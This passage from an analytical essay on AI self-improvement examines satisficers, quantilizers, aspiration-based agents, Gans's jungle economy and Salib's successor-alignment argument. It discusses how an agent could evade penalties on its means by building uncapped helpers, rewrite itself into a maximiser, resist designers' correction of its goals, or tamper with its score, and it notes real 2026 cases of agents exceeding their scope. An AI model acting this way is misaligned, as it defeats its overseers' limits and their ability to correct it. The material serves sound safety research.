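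In that history, our ancestors seem to have crossed a threshold when their brains became good enough to pass on knowledge and add to it, and their descendants then competed with other species for the same land. The studies of IQ and pay compare people who are all above that threshold and share the same schools, books and machines, so the small differences they find are compatible with a huge difference between species. We don't know whether there is another threshold above human ability. The human case gives some support to the idea but doesn't show where the threshold would be. An agent that believed there was one would have a strong reason to look for it.

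### Research mathematics

Mathematics is a better test of what intelligence can do alone, because it needs no physical materials such as uranium and a proof can be checked quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only problem in the set that no AI had yet solved.

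OpenAI also announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. According to News India Times, the company had described its models three years earlier as good at grade-school mathematics. When Naam's essay appeared, many people credited the Navier–Stokes result to a large group of agents working together. If they were right, parallel agents can sometimes do more on a very hard problem than his experiments suggest.

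This is strong evidence that greater intelligence continued to bring gains beyond the human level in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how much a given increase in intelligence adds, because the two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different sets of problems, and a test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't measure further gains. Mathematics also has the features that favour AI most: clear answers, fast feedback and almost no physical inputs. New theorems may help an engineer who wants stronger bridges, but building them still requires materials such as steel.

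### Chaos and slow experiments

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. That takes about ten doublings, so the forecast is good for about 20 days. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely adds about 3.3 doublings, or less than a week, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds about 20 days.

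Exponentially better measurement therefore extends the forecast only linearly. More intelligence can improve the model of the atmosphere and make better use of the measurements, as AI has already done in weather forecasting, but it can't recover details that no instrument recorded. A smarter agent might do better to build more instruments, or to change its plans so they don't depend on next month's weather.

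Slow experiments also limit what extra intelligence is worth. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is. If a researcher tests one treatment at a time and each has a chance p of working, the expected time to find one that works is 5/p years. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts this from 50 years to 10, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves only about seven months. According to El País, a new treatment also needs factories and regulatory approval before it can help anyone.

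Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with agents that choose which hypotheses to test. An agent of intelligence b picks a good hypothesis with probability b and otherwise chooses at random. If a share h of the hypotheses are good, the chance that its next test is useful is

b + (1 − b) × h

When one hypothesis in ten is good, an agent with b = 0.9 makes progress 4.8 times as fast as one with b = 0.1. The smarter agent's advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

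In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that chose tests perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one, because it still had to wait for the results. The simulations assume that intelligence never shortens a test. A real researcher can sometimes find an early sign of the outcome, design one experiment that settles several questions, or replace an experiment with a calculation. These options can shorten the wait where good theory exists, as in much of engineering, but not where the outcome itself takes a long time to appear, as with the effects of a drug over decades.

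### Which goals reward a smarter agent

An agent has a steep payoff curve if its goal is just out of reach or if it is in a close contest for a large prize. The curve can also stay steep for a long time if the agent has many unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, or if its goal lets it use early results to get more machines, money and data. Examples include proving theorems, finding flaws in software and winning a market from an equal competitor.

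Extra intelligence adds little for an agent that already does nearly as well as anyone could, such as a mail sorter that misplaces one letter in a million. It also adds little if the agent has to wait for something that thinking can't speed up, such as a lathe, a harvest or a patient's recovery. Such an agent would gain more from a second lathe or a better sensor than from more intelligence.

For many goals, extra intelligence helps a lot at first and little later. An agent looking for a cure may gain a great deal from becoming smart enough to pick the right molecule, but almost nothing from becoming smarter once the trial has begun. To decide whether to improve, it needs to know how much more intelligence would help now, which can change suddenly when a problem is solved or a rival appears.

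## Whether a limited goal or limited means keep an agent limited

An agent whose goal is nearly complete has little to gain from becoming smarter. Designers might hope to keep an agent limited by giving it a goal it can finish, such as making nine paperclips. Whether this works depends on how they build the limit into the agent's decision-making, and people often confuse three ways of doing this.

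A bounded maximiser gets credit for each of its first nine clips and none after that, and it picks the plan with the highest expected credit. In the version that started the debate, a satisficer values every clip equally but accepts any plan that it expects to yield at least nine. A searcher with a stopping rule examines plans one at a time and stops when examining another would take more effort than the likely improvement is worth.

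| Plan | Bounded maximiser's expected credit | Satisficer's expected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten clips, with a 99% chance of success | 8.91 | 9.9 |
| Build a factory, with a 99.999% chance of a million clips | 8.99991 | 999,990 |
| Take a 1% chance of 1,000 clips | 0.09 | 10 |

The bounded maximiser builds the factory. The satisficer would accept any of the three plans, and its target doesn't determine which one it takes. A searcher that uses the same credit as the bounded maximiser will probably make the ten clips if it thinks of that plan first, because no other plan could add more than 0.09.

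Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s, had something close to the searcher in mind. People can't compare every option, so they take the first one that is good enough. They raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. If the quality of each option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each look costs c, the best standard is the x at which

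(1 − x)² / 2 = c

The left side is the expected gain from one more look. At c = 0.02 the standard is 0.8, and the search takes five looks on average. If the agent becomes a hundred times faster, so that a look costs 0.0002, the standard rises to 0.98 and the search takes 50 looks on average. The agent's expected result after costs equals its standard, so the speedup raises that result only from 0.8 to 0.98, and no further improvement can add more than 0.02.

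### Why a bounded maximiser wants more certainty

*Mild optimization*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car has no value in itself. But the AI can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, because its camera may be faulty. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it would prefer turning all reachable matter into pink cars to either plan if that raised the chance slightly further. Bostrom's goal of making exactly 32 paperclips only appears limited, for the same reason. A capped task justifies only a finite investment in speed, but an agent can always try to become a little more certain.

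A smarter agent can check its work better and foresee more accidents, so a bounded maximiser still has a reason to improve itself. That reason is often weak, and a small cost on effort can outweigh it. Take an agent with a capability of A = 1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, and let that chance fall in inverse proportion to capability. If capability is free, the agent wants as much as it can get. If each extra unit costs c, on a scale where success is worth 1, it should stop at

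A = √(0.01 / c)

With c = 0.0001, the agent makes itself ten times as capable before starting the job. With c = 0.01 or more, it doesn't improve itself at all. For this to keep the agent limited, the agent has to care about c, and c has to stay high. An agent that finds a way to make c a hundred times smaller will want ten times as much capability.

A penalty on side effects can lead to the same excess. An agent that tries to minimize its impact will keep searching for strange ways to reduce it a little further. If the measure of impact has a subtle flaw, the agent is likely to find it.

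### Satisficers that build maximisers

A satisficer accepts anything that meets its target, so it can ignore tiny further gains. In Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips. It is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it doesn't make more or keep recounting the ones it has. Armstrong argued that it may still be as dangerous as a maximiser if it can rewrite itself.

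Armstrong compared what happens when a maximiser and a satisficer are in charge of the same goal, U:

E(U with a maximiser) ≥ E(U with a satisficer)

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So whenever a satisficer could reach its target by carrying out some plan, it could also do so by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier.

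The inequality makes a maximiser an acceptable successor but not a necessary one. The rest of the argument depends on rewriting being easy, and an agent that wants ten paperclips may find it even easier to make them. A reader asked Armstrong why a satisficer that expected to do well enough would not stay as it was. He replied that becoming a maximiser would be enough to meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not be. If staying a satisficer were always enough, the agent would be content from the start and never do any work.

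Another reader came up with a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine clips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine clips and, if she refuses those, ten. Sally knows that she will accept nine because that is enough for her, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, and her expected prize would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin lands.

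Sally has this trouble because she chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the nine clips and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer of this kind already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. That is true of the game show, where only one strategy reaches the target. Another reader pointed out that when several strategies reach it, this satisficer can still choose among them as it did before.

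Much of the discussion under Armstrong's post was about what a satisficer is. One reader contrasted two formulas:

min(E[clips], 9) and E[min(clips, 9)]

An agent that uses the formula on the left would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 clips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that uses the one on the right would assign almost no value to that gamble and would make nine clips instead. A critic of Armstrong's definition thought that the limit belongs inside the utility function, as in the formula on the right. Otherwise, the critic argued, the agent is like a man who wants all the money he can get and obeys the law only until he finds a way to disable it. Armstrong answered that an agent with the limit inside its utility function is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility. They eventually agreed about how each agent would behave, but not about which one to call a satisficer.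 Neither definition gives a designer what he wants, since the first agent may become a maximiser and the second already is one.

### Which successors an agent would approve

An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve of a successor that thinks as it does in that respect. It is reflectively stable if it would build only successors of that kind. The satisficer, an example from Arbital's *Reflective stability*, is consistent because it would approve of building another satisficer, but it isn't stable because it may be equally willing to build a maximiser. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because it builds only other paperclip maximisers. Stability therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and an agent can keep the same goal for ever while its intelligence keeps rising.

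*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would want to change its own goal or its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. In the main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future.

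A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as before, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for how modifying itself would change its behaviour. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 if it keeps playing chess properly and 0.1 if it stops caring about chess.

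| Agent | Value of typing the command | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. The designers don't have to punish self-modification to get this result, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Of the three, Omohundro's claim that agents guard their goals is true only of the realistic agent.

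A realistic maximiser with a capped goal will keep pursuing it. But the proof depends on the agent rejecting every policy that is even slightly worse than the best one. A satisficer that foresees the effects of its changes equally well will accept any successor that meets its target, including a maximiser. The theorem also has little to do with becoming smarter, because the agent already acts optimally and knows what each change to itself would do. The theorem doesn't settle whether the agent would tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. A realistic agent also resists its designers' attempts to correct its utility function, so they may be unable to fix a badly set cap.

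### A ceiling as well as a floor

A maximiser can meet any achievable minimum, but it will overshoot an upper limit. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, therefore considered agents that have to keep their expected utility within a range. If the range were 4 to 6, a successor that pushed expected utility to 10 would fail.

These agents can need circular preferences to hit their target, although Omohundro expected a capable agent to remove such preferences. In Armstrong's example, the target is an average of 5, and three actions yield 0, 5 and 10. One of them, chosen at random, will be unavailable, and the agent has to decide in advance which of the remaining two it would take in each case. A maximiser would take 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 10 over 0, for an average of 8.3. An agent that took 5 whenever it could and otherwise took 10 would average 6.7, which is still too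 high. Only two of the eight possible policies average 5, and both are circular. One of them takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0.

The agent can avoid the circle by waiting to see which action disappears. It then takes 5 if it can and otherwise chooses at random between 0 and 10. With slightly different numbers, waiting doesn't work and the agent has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. Armstrong described the design as highly unstable because it will usually change into something else very quickly. The agent isn't reflectively stable, though it doesn't become a maximiser.

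The agent also has a reason to avoid information, because once its expectation is inside the range, any news might push it out. For example, an agent that has to keep its belief in some claim between 0.4 and 0.6 may decide not to watch a video that would show whether the claim is true. Similarly, a satisficer that must never let its expectation drop below the target could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could reach it.

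The most serious weakness is that an agent with a moderate expected utility may still follow an extreme plan. If a dangerous plan is worth 100, an agent that follows it with a probability of 5 per cent, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected utility of 5, in the middle of the range. Armstrong accepted that an agent could mix a maximising plan with deliberate inefficiency, and that in this respect the design was no better than a satisficer.

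### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how strongly an agent can favour any one action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it needs a base distribution γ, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and selects from the top down until the base probabilities of the selected actions add up to a set share, q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

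If the base consists of 1,000 equally likely ways to invest a sum of money, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the 100 that it rates highest. Each of those goes from a 1 in 1,000 chance to a 1 in 100 chance, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. In general,

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

The utility function may leave out some harms, such as a market crash in the case of the investor's program. Since no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew an action from the base. The limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Taylor shows that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

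The next table shows what the agent gains from taking the added risk if the values of the actions in the base follow a bell curve.

| q | Average gain over the base, in standard deviations | Greatest possible multiple of the base's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1,000 |

Unlike a bounded maximiser, a quantilizer reaches a point where more intelligence no longer helps it make a given choice. Greater intelligence helps it rank actions correctly, but once the ranking is right, it still has to pick at random from the same group of top-ranked actions.

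A satisficer may build a maximiser because maximising is a good way to satisfice, but it usually isn't a good way to quantilize. If only one person in ten million would respond to a task by building a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 100,000 chance of doing so. This protection depends on the base distribution. If one programmer in 200 would hand the task to a powerful optimiser, and such plans score well, they could make up half of the top 1 per cent from which the quantilizer chooses.

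The guarantee also weakens when the agent chooses many times. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately, with q = 0.1, can make a particular series of six actions up to a million times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. A harder limit is that the agent can't do much better than the people it imitates. *Mild optimization* notes that if a good long-run outcome is very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would probably fail to achieve it. For example, choosing from the top 1 per cent of what people already do would give an agent little help in finding a cure that nobody has come close to finding.

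### Agents with aspirations

Jobst Heitzig and others in the SatisfIA project want to do without a utility function. Their agent receives an aspiration, which in the simplest case is a number that some expected total must equal. It calculates the lowest and highest totals it could reach from its current situation, and any aspiration between the two is feasible.

In the project's example, an agent at home wants apples from a market. It can walk, which always gets it there, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so the expected total is between 3 and 6 if it walks and between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport. If its aspiration is four apples and it walks, it should buy three with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3, which averages four. If its aspiration is three apples and it takes public transport,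 its target is halfway between 2 and 4. On arrival it raises its target to halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5 apples. Because it arrives with probability 2/3, the overall average is still three.

Averages are as dangerous here as they were for Armstrong's agents. SatisfIA warns about an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could get the right average by choosing at random, with suitable odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid this, SatisfIA's agent randomizes between one action that would fall a little short of the aspiration and another that would go a little beyond it. In the simplest case, it has already calculated the most extreme plans to find its range, so only a rule keeps it from using them.

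Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several measures. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost form a set of points. With two measures, the agent finds three reference plans whose expected results form a triangle that overlaps the acceptable set. By mixing these plans, it can achieve any expected result inside the triangle. At each step it may choose one action almost freely, and it gives some probability to other actions that pull the average back towards the set. It then uses a smaller or shifted version of the set as its goal for the next step.

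Many plans usually satisfy an aspiration, whereas a maximiser rarely has more than one best plan. Designers can therefore have an agent with an aspiration favour the safer plans. Dima and colleagues suggest, for example, that the agent prefer actions that resemble those of a trusted default policy and avoid situations from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings if it malfunctioned. They advise using these safety measures only to make safer actions more likely, because maximising any of them would bring back the original problem. Even an aspiration that sets only a minimum can become more restrained over time, because the acceptable set may shrink until it no longer includes the maximum.

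An agent that can already meet its aspiration has no reason to become more capable, which is what a designer of a limited agent would want. But the guarantee holds only if the world has a finite number of states, never returns to an earlier one, and works as the agent's model predicts. SatisfIA also assumes that people write the decision rule by hand, which excludes a single large neural network that has learned how to act. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent could learn the reference plans when there is only one measure. Nobody has shown that the guarantee extends to agents built on language models. The agent might also be free to build a powerful helper, unless one of the safety measures penalizes this.

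### Handing the work to an uncapped helper

A designer who can't find a safe way to limit the goal may try to limit the means, for instance by penalizing the agent for its computing time. Suppose finishing a job scores 1 and each hour of the agent's own computing subtracts 0.001. If the agent does the job itself in 200 hours, it loses 0.2. If it spends five hours writing a helper and starting it on other people's machines, it loses only 0.005, even if the helper runs for a million hours. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to build a helper whose computing isn't penalized.

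*Mild optimization* compares this to a clever but lazy person who builds an AI because that takes less effort than doing the job. In Omohundro's example, an agent similarly gets around a ban on self-modification by building proxy agents. A reader of Armstrong's 2011 post saw this as the real problem with satisficers. They may not want to become maximisers, but they can reach many targets quickly by building a helper that gathers resources, and the helper may keep gathering them after the satisficer has met its target.

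An obvious reply is to penalize the agent for whatever its helpers do. The million hours would then carry a penalty of 1,000, far more than the job is worth, but the agent could still use a helper as restrained as itself. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a helper. A thermostat pushes part of the world towards a chosen state, as an agent does, and there is no clear line between a thermostat and a full agent. Counting every such device would leave the agent hardly able to use a tool, while counting only full agents would let it get much of the same benefit from something slightly simpler.

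Designers could avoid the problem by hard-coding every step of the agent's reasoning so that it never maximises, and by forbidding it to build anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. That would keep the agent limited, but it would also prevent most of the work people want a capable AI to do.

Some limits on means are harder than others to get around by using a helper. A deadline binds the helper as well as the agent, though a helper with more machines can do more before the deadline. A spending limit holds if the bank enforces it and the helper has no other source of money. Permissions hold if the agent can pass on only those it has and the helper can't acquire its own. AI agents went beyond their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so a limit that exists only as an instruction is weak. A limit may also hold for years only because the agent can't build a useful helper,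 and then fail once it can.

*Mild optimization* recommends using several limits together: a small task that the agent can clearly finish, a penalty on side effects, and a way of choosing that doesn't pursue tiny improvements. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. A small task gives the agent little reason to look for a way around its limits, and a penalty on side effects makes building a powerful helper less attractive. The agent also has reason to do a small job itself, because a much smarter helper might not do what the agent wants.

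## The risk that the successor wants something else

An agent that builds a smarter helper has to get a more capable system to do what it wants, which is the same problem its own makers faced. AI researchers call this alignment, and nobody has a reliable solution. Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a system more powerful than itself and sends it to collect the world's steel. The paperclip AI realises its mistake when the new system starts taking apart the computers that the paperclip AI runs on. It tries to disable the new system, which destroys the paperclip AI because it can't collect steel once it is off.

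An agent that foresees this has a reason to stay as it is, even if more intelligence would help it a great deal. That reason is stronger when the successor is more likely to go wrong and when the agent has more to lose.

### Gans's jungle economy

According to Salib, only one academic paper before his own had formally examined whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself. That paper came from economics. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a "jungle economy", in which agents take resources from one another instead of trading. Each agent has a strength, s, and can take everything from anyone weaker at no cost. People's strengths run from 0 to 1. A new paperclip AI starts with no strength and no resources, but it can spend resources on becoming stronger. If people of strength s hold resources f(s), and reaching strength y costs c(y), the AI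 ends up with

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose people's resources total 1 and are spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. If c(y) = y²/4, every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, so the AI continues until it has taken everything. If c(y) = y², further increases use more than they bring in once y passes 0.5, so the AI leaves the stronger half of humanity alone. To get started, the AI also needs to take or earn enough from the weakest people to build the strength it will use against the next weakest.

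In this version the AI makes itself stronger directly. Gans then adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have specific goals.
- Gaining power takes abilities that are specialised for gaining power.

Together they mean that the paperclip AI can become powerful only by switching on a specialist whose goal is power. The specialist would soon be stronger than its creator, and would take its creator's resources and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no clips, whereas without the specialist it would make some, so it never switches the specialist on. It will employ research AIs, for instance to find a way of making clips from wood, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. The paperclip AI gets better at its work but never becomes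 able to seize anything, so it has to trade for resources. Gans concludes that it can't make people worse off.

Salib considers the model's assumptions debatable. He objects to the claims that self-improvement has to go through narrow specialists and that the AI can't solve the alignment problem. Gans doesn't list the second claim as one of his two assumptions, but his proof depends on it, because a specialist that reliably handed over what it took would be well worth having.

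Gans discusses both weaknesses himself. The first is that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of gathering resources and passing them on. Gans replies that the specialist would have to switch itself off when it had finished, but it could never be certain that nobody needed it any more, so it would stay on and keep gathering power. The bounded maximiser also keeps acting because it is never certain, and a specialist that ignored tiny probabilities would not have this problem. The second is that a single AI could learn new skills and keep its original goal. Such an AI would not need specialists and would go back to taking whatever it could. Gans writes that his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this, and he calls for more research on it.

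The separation between research and power is also doubtful in practice. An AI that finds a new way into a bank's computers has both done research and gained power. In the model, an AI that is sure it would lose control of its successor won't build one, whatever its goal, but a real agent would seldom be sure.

### Why copying the objective may not be enough

Salib argues that an AI only appears to have an advantage over its makers in specifying what a successor should want. The apparent advantage is that people find it hard to write down what they want, while software can exactly copy an AI's objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour during training.

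An AI and its successor can come into conflict even if they share the same reward formula, partly because of how the formula assigns credit. Suppose it rewards an AI for each paperclip that the AI itself makes. The successor is then rewarded for its own clips, so the two compete for the same steel, and the successor is better at competing. A formula that counted every clip in the world would remove the conflict, but it would be a poor way to train an AI, which would learn very little from getting credit for the output of factories it had nothing to do with.

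The agent could go further and have the successor serve the same formula, running on the same hardware and producing the same number. Even this may fail, because the agent itself may not care about the formula. Training can cause goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with reward during training but doesn't always do so elsewhere. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a simple game. Each chest needed a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When researchers put the AI in a version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

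Human evolution produced a similar mismatch. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants, yet people want food and sex for their own sake. Even after learning about evolution, few people make having as many descendants as possible their main goal.

Suppose an AI is rewarded for making paperclips, makes them by bending metal, and comes to value bending. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips and scores higher, so the first AI has built a powerful rival for its metal. The first AI could not have prevented this by copying its real goal into the successor, because training had spread that goal over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

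An AI that changes itself instead of building a separate system has the same problem. *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), an interview about the paper, discusses whether such an AI is more like a person who goes to school, who doesn't usually worry about coming out as an enemy. Salib answers that further training can change what any system pursues. A paperclip maker that added weights to its own network and trained them might end up tampering with the software that records its score. It couldn't rely on restoring a backup, because the altered agent, with its new goals, would not want to go back.

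Salib gives three reasons to expect misgeneralisation in highly capable agents. Many goals would earn reward in training, so the agent will probably come across an unintended one early, and reward will then reinforce it. A concrete goal such as finding food is also easier to plan around than an abstract one such as having descendants. Finally, developers discard systems that visibly chase the score itself. These reasons make it unsafe to assume that copying a formula also copies the goal. They don't establish how often the goal fails to carry over, and an agent deciding whether to build a successor needs at least a rough estimate of that.

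### Three abilities in six orders

An agent holds back only if it knows about the danger and can't remove it. Salib therefore looks at the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved system might have other goals, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. There are six possible orders.

| | Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people |
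|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | improve, see the risk, align | improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | moderate |
| 2 | improve, align, see the risk | improves without a pause | high |
| 3 | see the risk, improve, align | waits until it can align | low |
| 4 | see the risk, align, improve | waits until it can improve | low |
| 5 | align, see the risk, improve | improves as soon as it can | high |
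| 6 | align, improve, see the risk | improves as soon as it can | high |

Salib's danger ratings are first estimates, and two of them are hard to reconcile. He rates one of orders 4 and 5 low and the other high, even though in both the AI can already align a successor by the time it can build one, so it never has a reason to hold back. Order 1 could also be worse than moderate if the AI improved for a long time before it noticed the risk.

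Salib thinks order 3 is by far the most likely, because AI systems usually solve easier problems before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it has to understand this and also know more about machine learning than anyone does now. Alignment is harder still. Capable AIs that share their maker's goals are a rare kind, so anyone trying to build one will probably find many ways to build the other kinds first. People fit the same pattern, since most can follow the argument about AI risk, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

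From this he predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. An AI of that level would understand the danger and decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment. People would be working on the same problem with about the same ability, and would have a fair chance of solving it first. They could then align the existing AIs, whose later improvements would be safe for people too. But people could lose this chance by building systems smarter than themselves before alignment is solved.

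The other orders worry Salib less than the table suggests. Orders 4, 5 and 6 require aligning an AI to be easier than improving one. If it were, people could expect to manage it soon, since they can already improve AI. If the ability to align an AI came even before the ability to see the risk, goals and ability would have to be connected in a way that made capable systems turn out aligned without anyone trying.

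An AI may not need to see the risk before it can improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own tools and raised their scores, and the procedure didn't require them to have any idea of their goals. Salib excludes such narrow systems because his argument is about agents that weigh their options, but he calls attempts to build the narrow systems a serious danger. A company that wants faster progress may well prefer a system that makes improvements without considering whether it will like the result.

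The plateau also helps people only if they solve alignment before the AIs do. An AI that learns to pass on its own goals no longer has that reason to wait, and its goals may still be bad for everyone else. In the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Salib accepts that a system slightly smarter than people might solve alignment faster than they do. He concludes only that people shouldn't assume an AI will improve itself as soon as it can. The years since he made the prediction are not a good test of it, because companies decide whether to train the next model and the existing models can't stop them.

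### How much trust is enough

Neither Gans nor Salib works out how much an agent would have to trust its successor, so the thresholds below come from a separate, simple calculation. Trust, p, is the agent's own estimate of the probability that its successor will pursue the same goals. The calculation assumes, as Gans's model does, that a successor with other goals leaves the agent with nothing.

Take an agent whose results are proportional to its capability, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible. By itself it would achieve 1. A loyal successor that is m times as capable would achieve m, so the agent can expect p × m if it builds one. Building is the better choice if

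p > 1/m

If a successor would be ten times as capable as the agent, the agent needs only 10 per cent confidence that the successor won't betray it. It would therefore go ahead even if it put the chance of betrayal as high as 89 per cent.

Now take an agent with a capped goal, which it either achieves or doesn't. Its present chance of success is q0, and a loyal successor would raise that chance to q1. It should build if

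p > q0/q1

An agent that is already 90 per cent sure of achieving its goal has reason to build a successor only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the successor will share that goal. This is true however capable the successor is, because q1, its chance of success if it shares the goal, can't be higher than 1.

| Agent and successor | Result alone | Result with a loyal successor | Trust needed |
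|---|---|---|---|
| Results proportional to capability, successor 10 times as able | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Results proportional to capability, successor 1.1 times as able | 1 | 1.1 | 91% |
| Results that grow as 1 + ln A, successor 10 times as able | 1 | 3.3 | 30% |
| Capped goal, success unlikely at present | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Capped goal, success likely at present | 0.9 | 0.99 | 91% |

A cap on the goal therefore doesn't make an agent cautious unless the agent also has a good chance of achieving the goal alone. An agent that will almost certainly fail at a small task has little to lose, so it will accept a successor that it hardly trusts. Designers who also cap the agent's means can create this problem, for example by setting a deadline that it can't meet alone.

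An agent has reason to make a small improvement only if it trusts the result a great deal, because the gain is small. Small improvements may also deserve more trust, since a minor change has less room to alter the agent's goals. It takes about 24 improvements of 10 per cent each to make an agent ten times as capable. If each has a 91 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goals, the goals have about a 10 per cent chance of surviving all 24, which is no better than a single tenfold leap at the lowest acceptable trust. Taking small steps is worthwhile only if the whole series is safer than the single leap.

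The thresholds also assume that a failed successor achieves nothing towards the agent's goal. Suppose the agent could still recover half of what it would have achieved alone, perhaps because it kept some resources out of the successor's reach. The trust needed for the tenfold gain then drops from 10 to 5 per cent, and the trust needed by the agent with a 90 per cent chance of success drops from 91 to 83 per cent. If a disloyal successor would work against the goal and undo as much as the agent could have achieved alone, the threshold for the tenfold gain rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

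### Why an uncapped agent keeps gambling

An agent that gets through one such gamble soon faces another, because its successor can build a successor in turn. Suppose each generation is ten times as capable as the last, and each can trust the next with a probability of 0.9. An agent that is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its expected result, compares 0.9 × 10 = 9 with 1 and builds. Its successor makes the same comparison and builds as well. The chance that the original goals survive ten generations is

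0.9^10 = 0.35

By then the expected result is about 3.5 billion times what the first agent could have achieved alone, but there is a 65 per cent chance that the actual result is nothing. After 50 generations the chance that the goals survive is 0.5 per cent. The expected result is even higher, so the agent still prefers to go on.

Omohundro expected capable agents to protect their goals. This agent values its goal but still risks it, because each successful gamble multiplies what it stands to gain. Like the agent that postpones its work forever, it always has a reason to continue, and if it keeps gambling for long enough, it will almost certainly lose everything.

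A capped agent eventually stops building successors. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent chance of reaching its goal, and each loyal successor halves the chance of failure. Each successor again has a 90 per cent chance of being loyal.

| Generations built | Chance of success if all are loyal | Chance that all are loyal | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 50% |
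| 2 | 78% | 81% | 63% |
| 3 | 89% | 73% | 65% |
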